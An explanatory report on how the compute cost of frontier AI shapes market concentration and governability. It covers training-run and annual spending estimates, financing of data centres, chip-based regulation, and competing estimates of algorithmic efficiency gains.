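# How the compute cost of frontier AI shapes who can lead and what can be regulated

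## What are compute intensity, concentration and governability?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from data through enormous amounts of arithmetic. *Compute intensity* is the amount of computing power a developer needs to build the most capable current systems. *Concentration* is how few companies or states can develop such systems, and *governability* is whether a public authority can see, limit or steer their development without excessive burden. A common argument links the three. If the best AI needs vast and expensive data centres, only a few organisations can build it, and governments can monitor them. Clever methods and modest hardware, if they were enough, would let too many organisations build it for anyone to monitor them all. The argument is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which have much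 better evidence than others.

### Compute, FLOP and what the chips do

*Compute* is the computing power used to develop or run AI. Analysts measure it in operations, chips or money. The unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations, such as 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), while the speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second.

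*What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI, compares the power draw of one AI chip to that of a countertop microwave and its price to that of a new car. A common type can perform just under 10^15 operations per second, but it reaches only a fraction of that speed in practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training. At 35 per cent, one chip would need about 1,800 years to complete a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4. Finishing in a hundred days would take some 6,700 chips, which would cost between $24 million and $48 million to rent at the prices Denain and Wu use, $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 25 times as much compute.

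AI companies use their chips for three purposes. *Training compute* is used to produce a particular model. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes training as exposing a model to massive datasets and teaching it to recognise patterns and make predictions. *Experimental compute* is used for research before the final training run, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released to the public. *Inference compute* is used to run the finished model when someone asks it a question or sets it a task.

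The quoted cost of a model often covers only the final training run, which is the smaller part of the cost of development. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models. The share was about 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. These estimates cover only three companies. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference, which is the computation used to serve users.

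### Four questions about cost

The *frontier* consists of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The USCC glossary adds that developers often train such models with the most compute available. That is a fair description, but making it part of the definition would assume that frontier systems need large amounts of compute. A system that matched the most capable models using modest compute would still be at the frontier.

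People who argue about whether frontier AI is "expensive" tend to conflate four questions: what it costs to lead, what it costs to match last year's leader, what it costs to run a finished model, and whether the chips must be in one place.

Leading means building something better than anyone else has. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Chips that do more work per dollar account for most of the difference. These trends show what leaders have spent. It is harder to establish whether a leader has to spend that much, since a rich company in a race may buy more than it needs. The cost of leading also includes experiments, because a developer at the frontier has nobody ahead of it to learn from.

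The cost of matching an older AI capability falls quickly. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, reports these figures and attributes the fall to two causes. The amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, and better methods, known as *algorithmic progress*, halved the compute needed for the task every nine months. Over four years, those rates multiply to a reduction of about 160-fold, close to the 200-fold drop in price.

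Heim and Pilz then separate two consequences of rising efficiency. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that every actor, including the richest, gets more performance for the same money. A follower can therefore reach last year's frontier cheaply while this year's moves out of its reach. The compute used to train an old frontier model soon becomes small relative to what is available. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one Microsoft site in Atlanta could have repeated GPT-4's training 23 times a month.

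Followers may also spend less on experiments, because they can read publications, study the leader's model or train on its outputs (a technique called *distillation*). If so, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research budgets. MiniMax's figures fit that prediction but Z.ai's do not, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion.

Running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Serving millions of customers still takes huge data centres, and some recent models give better answers when they compute for longer, so getting the most out of a finished model can also take a lot of compute. But someone who has stolen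 or downloaded a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it work, does not need the hardware that trained it.

The remaining question is whether the chips must sit in one place. Chips working on the same training run have to exchange results constantly, and ordinary internet connections are slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 would take 5,000 years with the simplest method and a typical home upload speed. Better techniques cut the traffic drastically, but in late 2025 the largest models trained over the internet had still used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. A single large company could distribute a run much more easily. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds it technically feasible to spread one run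 across dozens of sites thousands of kilometres apart, connected by dedicated fibre. Such a run would still be easy to find, because one owner would be operating a string of large industrial plants. Thousands of scattered small machines would be much harder for a regulator to deal with, even if together they used as much compute.

Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, the $5 image classifier is good evidence that matching an existing system gets cheap, but no evidence that building a leading one does.

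### Who develops, who has access, and who can intervene

Concentration here refers to development, and a technology with very few developers can still have very many users. Epoch AI tracks five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI), while OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. A developer can widen access further by publishing an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download and run, without enabling any new organisation to build a frontier system from scratch.

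AI developers do not always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of a world stock that Epoch had estimated at nearly 16 million. That left more than half of the world's AI compute for other uses.

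Governability is the degree to which governments could restrain AI development, whether or not they choose to. Barnett considers it worth preserving so that major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. He argues that a ban on training runs above a certain size can work only if advanced models require large clusters that someone can monitor, and if any model that a developer could train below the limit is not dangerous. Barnett has in mind a very demanding kind of control that would hold between rival states. A government that only wants companies to report their safety tests needs much less control.

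### Why regulators look at chips

*Compute governance* means regulating AI through the chips, data centres and training runs it depends on. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute matters more than anything else a regulator could easily control, because more of it has reliably produced more capable models, and that four properties make it practical to govern.

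Compute is *detectable* because a frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips in buildings the size of several football fields, with a correspondingly large power supply. It is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. It is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and manufacturers publish the chips' speeds. Its *supply chain is also concentrated*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

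The other inputs to AI are harder to govern than compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy once it is out; in the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it. Sastry and colleagues also explain that rules on the use of AI would not be enough by themselves, because a single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that no authority could find every copy. Intervention is therefore easiest at the training stage, where control over compute could help governments see who is building what, influence who gets the resources, and enforce rules.

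The argument has held up unevenly. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview still finds the same bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML, with three firms making most of the specialised memory. Excludability looks weaker, since Epoch AI estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total compute. On quantifiability, laws such as the EU's AI Act already attach duties to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

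Dangerous training is easy to detect only as long as it needs a data centre. Algorithmic progress could remove that need, even though data centres themselves would remain easy to detect. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they list algorithmic progress among the limits of their proposal.

### Three assumptions about cost

Most views about the future of AI make one of three assumptions about what frontier AI requires, and each assumption has implications for who can lead and what can be regulated.

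- **Costly to lead and to follow.** The frontier needs the largest runs, and older capabilities stay expensive to match. This suggests few serious developers of any kind, nearly all of them within reach of rules on large data centres.
- **Costly to lead, cheap to follow.** The frontier needs the largest runs, but others match it cheaply after a delay. This suggests few leaders with a crowd behind them, and chip-based rules that bind the leaders but only buy time against everyone else.
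- **Cheap to lead.** Modest compute is enough to reach the frontier itself. This suggests many possible leaders, and chip-based rules that miss most of them.

In Heim and Pilz's model, it is expensive to reach a capability first and cheap to match it later, under the simplifying assumption that all developers get the same efficiency gains and keep their spending constant. Some recent evidence is consistent with this. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model trailed frontier closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. However, that finding only measures the delay in one field and does not show that catching up was cheap.

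The links from compute cost to who leads and what can be regulated are hypotheses, and they could fail in several ways. There could be many leaders despite high costs if a dozen governments decide to pay. A few developers could also stay ahead when costs are low, if the decisive method stays secret or if richer developers apply the same method on more chips and pull ahead again. Even a few leaders who are easy to see may be hard to govern if they answer to rival states or have more political weight than the agency supervising them.

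All this matters to scenario planners, who write contrasting accounts of the future so that governments and companies can test their plans against each one. For them, the amount of compute that frontier AI requires is a *critical uncertainty*, a factor that matters a great deal and whose outcome is unknown. If planners don't state their assumptions about it, they can miss contradictions. For example, a scenario might have small groups everywhere building frontier systems while a licensing scheme for large data centres keeps dangerous training in check. But if small groups can build these systems, they probably don't need large data centres, so the scheme would miss them. Two planners can also agree that AI will stay in a few hands but mean different things by it, one because chips are scarce and the other because a single firm guards its methods. Chip licences would be a powerful tool in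 the first case but nearly useless in the second.

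## What does it cost to lead, and who can pay?

The largest training runs of 2026 probably cost between several hundred million and three billion dollars each. Many large companies could raise that much once, but far fewer can also pay for the experiments that precede a run and for a larger run the year after. Together, these costs come to tens of billions of dollars a year for each leading developer, and that total matters more than the cost of any single run in determining who can compete.

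### One training run

Leading developers rarely disclose how much compute a model took, so the figures here are outsiders' informed guesses. Grok 4's training run, the largest on Epoch AI's list, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. It projects 2 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028.

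Epoch AI converts FLOP into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip actually completes in an hour. With the chip and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, and at 35 per cent of peak speed, Grok 4's training run would cost between $600 million and $1.2 billion, and a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would cost between $1.6 billion and $3.1 billion. At 15 per cent of peak speed these costs would more than double, but newer chips would lower them.

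Poleg's *The price of the frontier* gives a lower estimate, based on Epoch AI's cost data up to July 2026. The most expensive run in that data cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. These figures include energy and a share of the hardware's purchase price, rather than what the chips would cost to rent. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and that looks about right by either method.

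### A year at the frontier

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion for 2026. If OpenAI splits that the way it split its compute in 2025, about half will go to research and development. A company that wanted to match OpenAI's research effort would then need about $25 billion a year, not counting the compute to serve customers.

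The data centres have grown too. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest in operation, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computers. By November the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

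Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the capital cost of that site at $35.8 billion, rising to $58 billion after an expansion due in early 2027. This agrees with the estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a little over threefold a year.

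Developers have to commit to much of this capacity years before they have the revenue to pay for it. In November 2026, Anthropic's updated prospectus for its stock market flotation disclosed spending commitments of $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). About $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). That averages roughly $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, reported separately in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

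Anthropic can pay its present bills. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter was an accounting charge on convertible notes, although Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing. Nolan gives the operating loss as only $567 million, which Anthropic blamed mainly on compute bought at short notice, at a much higher price than capacity under multi-year contracts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. Its long-term commitments are riskier. To recoup them, Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, and it could struggle to honour them if demand for its products is close to saturation.

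### Who lends the money

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan and explains how a young company could attract it.

Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy systems built on Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, a supplier of the systems, has promised to cover most of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the loan. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 per cent. The lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last, so the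 gap in interest rates overstates what the guarantee is worth. Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses on those if the rent stops.

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That conclusion already looks a little less secure. In October, Lü (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Anthropic was arranging another chip purchase, in which Blackstone funds would lend $9 billion at yields above 10 per cent. *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* describes lenders as more cautious now that so many AI companies want to borrow at once.

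The cloud companies that supply the labs are borrowing too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending on AI for the year at nearly $700 billion, and Epoch AI projected that spending at the five largest would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They are covering part of the difference with bonds. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread. Broadcom's guarantee is an example of circular financing, because a supplier takes on the risk that its own customer will not pay.

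These arrangements affect who can enter. Anthropic borrowed on good terms because two much larger companies backed it and stood to gain from the sale. A newcomer with equally good researchers but no such guarantor would pay more, if it could borrow on this scale at all.

### How many companies are at the frontier?

The natural criterion for leading is to have a public model among the strongest general-purpose systems available. In late 2026 three companies meet it: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with Gemini 4. All three are American, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

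Measured by compute at the end of 2025, the leaders also include Meta and SpaceXAI, the other two companies on Epoch AI's list of five. Both are American too. China's best developers are some months behind on capability and much further behind on hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

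Neither count is exact. The leading labs have stronger unreleased models, and the compute estimates overlap. Google DeepMind could have held anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Meta is a useful test of whether money alone can buy a place among the three. It has abundant advertising revenue, its Prometheus data centre was for a time the world's largest by computing capacity, and it is building another, Hyperion, with a planned 1,632 megawatts. On 12 October 2026 it released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job over many steps. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

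That is a large gap for a company with Meta's resources, though the comparison is imperfect. The score is for the standard version, and the Full version may come closer. Epoch AI is also unsure how Meta splits its compute between its frontier lab and the rest of its business, so Muse Wonder may have had less compute than Meta's total spending suggests.

Anthropic's record is further evidence that, among companies that can afford to compete at all, the biggest spender does not reliably win. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, but a year later it had one of the strongest models in the world. It is harder to say whether a developer could reach the frontier without spending tens of billions of dollars, because the main evidence against it is that nobody has done so yet.

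### Why high costs leave few competitors

A company pays much of the cost of a frontier model before it has any customers, and this cost is fixed, meaning it doesn't depend on how many customers the company gets. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and $50 per user per year to run. To break even in one year, a company with 10 million users would need to charge each of them $1,050, while a company with a billion users would need to charge only $60. If both charged $100, the larger company would make a $40 billion profit that year and the smaller one would lose $9.5 billion.

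The advantage has limits, because serving an extra user is cheap only compared with development. Copying ordinary software costs almost nothing, but a chatbot has to compute every answer. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that using AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Chips and software are becoming more efficient, but Axios notes that usage has grown faster, so total spending keeps rising. In the example, a company with 200 million users would have an average cost of $100 and could just survive at the leader's price. A big enough market can therefore support several developers, but not dozens.

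Revenue then pays for the next model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Companies spend this revenue on compute, and it also helps them borrow more. A company whose model falls behind loses customers and so has less money to catch up.

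Staff and data are harder to buy than chips. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, and hardware for 47 to 67 per cent. Few people have trained models at this scale, and the leading companies can outbid almost anyone for them. Epoch AI puts annualised revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Data may become a tighter limit as models grow. The LessWrong forecast projects that the largest model of 2028 will be short of training data by a factor of 4.5, which would waste some of the extra compute.

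In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analyse this cost structure and find fierce competition among the leading developers, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. They are concerned about *tipping*, in which one company pulls so far ahead that rivals cannot recover, and *vertical integration*, in which one company controls several stages of production. In a 2023 paper, they expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards *natural monopoly*, where one company can supply the market more cheaply than two. They expected intense competition behind the frontier.

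By late 2026 the market had not tipped towards a single company. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in reported revenue, although Lü points out that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Price cuts and discounts, which a monopolist would have had no reason to offer, took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Vertical integration has gone much further. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, develops Gemini and guarantees part of the rent on a competitor's data centres.

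Rising costs could still reduce the number of competitors if they grow faster than budgets. Suppose that the cost of entry is $1 billion in the first year and triples annually, while the budgets of ten companies double annually. Their first-year budgets are $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion, $3 billion, $2.5 billion, $2 billion, $1.6 billion, $1.4 billion, $1.2 billion and $1 billion.

| Years elapsed | Cost of entry | Largest budget | Companies able to pay |
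|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $8 billion | 10 |
| 1 | $3 billion | $16 billion | 7 |
| 2 | $9 billion | $32 billion | 5 |
| 3 | $27 billion | $64 billion | 3 |
| 4 | $81 billion | $128 billion | 2 |
| 5 | $243 billion | $256 billion | 1 |
| 6 | $729 billion | $512 billion | 0 |

The ratio of costs to budgets grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, so after *t* years a company can still pay the entry cost only if its starting budget was at least 1.5^*t* times the initial entry cost. A company with twice the budget of another lasts only 1.7 years longer, and two companies with equal budgets gain the same 1.7 years by merging.

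The scenario in the last row could not happen in practice, because the leaders' own spending largely sets the cost of entry. When even the richest company can no longer triple its spending, the cost of leading stops tripling, and companies that had dropped out may be able to compete again.

Real budgets have also grown much faster than in the example, at least at the top companies. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and a company's revenue has to grow by about 37 per cent a quarter to keep pace. Anthropic's grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third. According to You and Bye, technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. So it is mainly the other companies that struggle to keep up with rising costs. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do,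 according to Epoch AI.

### What keeps several companies in the race

Renting cloud compute spares a developer the $38 billion upfront cost of a data centre. Capacity is available to rent because most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the five leading labs. Even rivals sometimes supply it. Anthropic, for example, uses part of Colossus 2, whose chips belong to SpaceXAI. But renting mostly spreads the cost over time. Short-term capacity is expensive, as Anthropic's third quarter showed, and the cheaper long-term contracts produced its $895 billion of commitments.

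States can also pay. Lü reports that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and other investors from the United Arab Emirates were discussing investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI, as part of a funding round of about $30 billion. That would strengthen an existing leader. A government that wanted its own frontier developer would have to spend several times as much and then keep spending, because $10 billion would cover only about a quarter of the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

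Investors and suppliers often prefer to back more than one competitor. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe Anthropic's chip loan as the first deal on a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. A chip supplier gains from having several large customers, so it has reason to help the second and third companies stay in business, but much less reason to take the same risk on an eleventh. All these forces make a monopoly less likely but do little to increase the number of leaders.

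The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) similarly expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, while many capabilities behind the frontier become commodities that customers can get from widely available models. This finding draws on research and expert consultation, but the office gives no probability for it. Later events fit it well. In November, Meta added Muse Ember, which Artificial Analysis scored at 36, eight points below Muse Wonder. Muse Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task.

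Cheap models behind the frontier may help keep the number of companies at the frontier small. When many companies offer much the same capability, none of them can charge much for it, and their margins are too thin to fund a $25 billion research programme. The investor Xie Siyuan, whom Lü quotes, expects users to move towards mid-range models while profits move towards the leading ones. If Xie is right, a company could win many customers with a good, cheap model and still be unable to afford the next frontier training run.

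## How fast do better algorithms cut the cost of a given capability?

Good models behind the frontier get cheaper partly because algorithms improve. Published estimates of how much these improvements cut the training compute for a given capability range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. If a model needs 900 chips to train this year, one of equal capability would need 300 next year at the low estimate and 15 at the high one. The estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers are measuring different things.

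The term is slightly misleading, since most estimates also count improvements in training data. Researchers often multiply the compute a developer uses by the efficiency of its methods to get its *effective compute*. If a developer uses 10 times as much compute and its methods become 5 times as efficient, its effective compute grows 50-fold.

### What counts as the same capability

Many studies compare models that have the same *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its loss on this example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", and its overall loss is the average over a long test text. A model that always gave the right word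 a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Researchers can measure an algorithmic improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much compute a model would need to reach the same loss without it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes adding three well-known techniques to a small version of GPT-2, which together gave a gain of about 3.5.

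The method fails when the training data change too, because a model trained on text resembling the test has an unfair advantage. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) therefore compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Patel and Han took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than most other estimates, but the experiment used tiny models and only public methods.

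It also covered only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model in *post-training*, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and giving useful answers. *Catch-up* estimates are meant to include both stages. They track the least compute anyone has needed, by each date, to build a finished model that matches an existing one.

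### From 3-fold to 60-fold

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text such as WikiText and Penn Treebank. The research report *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)* gives the result as a halving of the required compute every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, which most people round to 3. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress over the decade than better methods did.

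*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with two similar ones: a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3-fold that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of open models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates a much higher rate from models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with capability scores from Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The lines implied that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

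Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now thinks the rate is well above 3-fold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an Epoch AI essay giving his own views, his best guess is 10-fold a year across all stages of training. The essay also lists the earlier estimates, including two from 2025, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and the other by Ho and colleagues.

| Estimate | Training covered | Yearly gain | Range |
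|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025), overall guess | Mostly pretraining, some post-training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho (2026), best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals in the first three rows and 80 per cent intervals in the last two. The first row's range is much wider than the original 5 to 14 months because it comes from a recalculation with newer data. All five ranges overlap, so the studies don't strictly contradict one another.

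### Why the estimates differ

Scher's method is simple, but it can overstate algorithmic progress when one company uses more compute than it needs. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Progress was obviously not that fast, and xAI had probably used more compute than necessary.

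Scher acknowledges a similar problem with Grok 3 and prefers the median across capability levels, which is 16-fold, because a few unusual models have little effect on it. Scher also found steep gains at capability levels where these models don't affect the result. Many proprietary models are missing because outsiders don't know their training compute, and Scher expects their absence to make the estimate too low, if anything.

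Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Distillation also makes catch-up look faster. In an early example that Ho cites, DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities while using 3 per cent of its training compute. Analysts normally count only the small model's compute, although it could not have existed without the large one. Followers do save compute this way, but a leader can't expect the same gain.

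Developers can also tune models to do well on the benchmarks researchers use, which exaggerates progress. Some methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a gain measured at one scale may not hold at another.

As a sense check, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data and methods that work better at larger scale could explain much of this, but isn't sure they can account for such a large gain.

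The catch-up estimates measure the right thing for working out how soon followers can catch up, but they use the least reliable data. The 3-fold figure covers a longer period, though most of that period came before developers put much effort into post-training.

### What OpenAI's loss record adds

Most of these estimates use models from before 2026, and progress may have accelerated since. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Companies usually keep such figures secret, but Pachocki released them to argue that developers should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

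The models were tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These losses mean that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

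Most of that improvement is very recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Excluding the unreleased model, they found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

More compute also lowers loss, and OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model, so we can't conclude that algorithmic progress is seven times faster. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which is what an estimate of efficiency needs. A 10-fold rise in effective compute could come from 10 times as many chips with no better methods, or from twice as many chips with methods 5 times as efficient.

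Rough arithmetic also makes a simple sevenfold speed-up hard to believe. If every 10-fold rise in effective compute lowers loss by the same amount, making loss fall seven times as fast means raising the yearly growth factor to the seventh power. If effective compute had been tripling each year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow 17-fold, which is fast but possible. So the sharp bend probably reflects how slow OpenAI's pretraining progress was before 2026 as much as how fast it is now.

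That fits an explanation by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and much more compute in quick succession. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives evidence of a long stall, pointing out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart.

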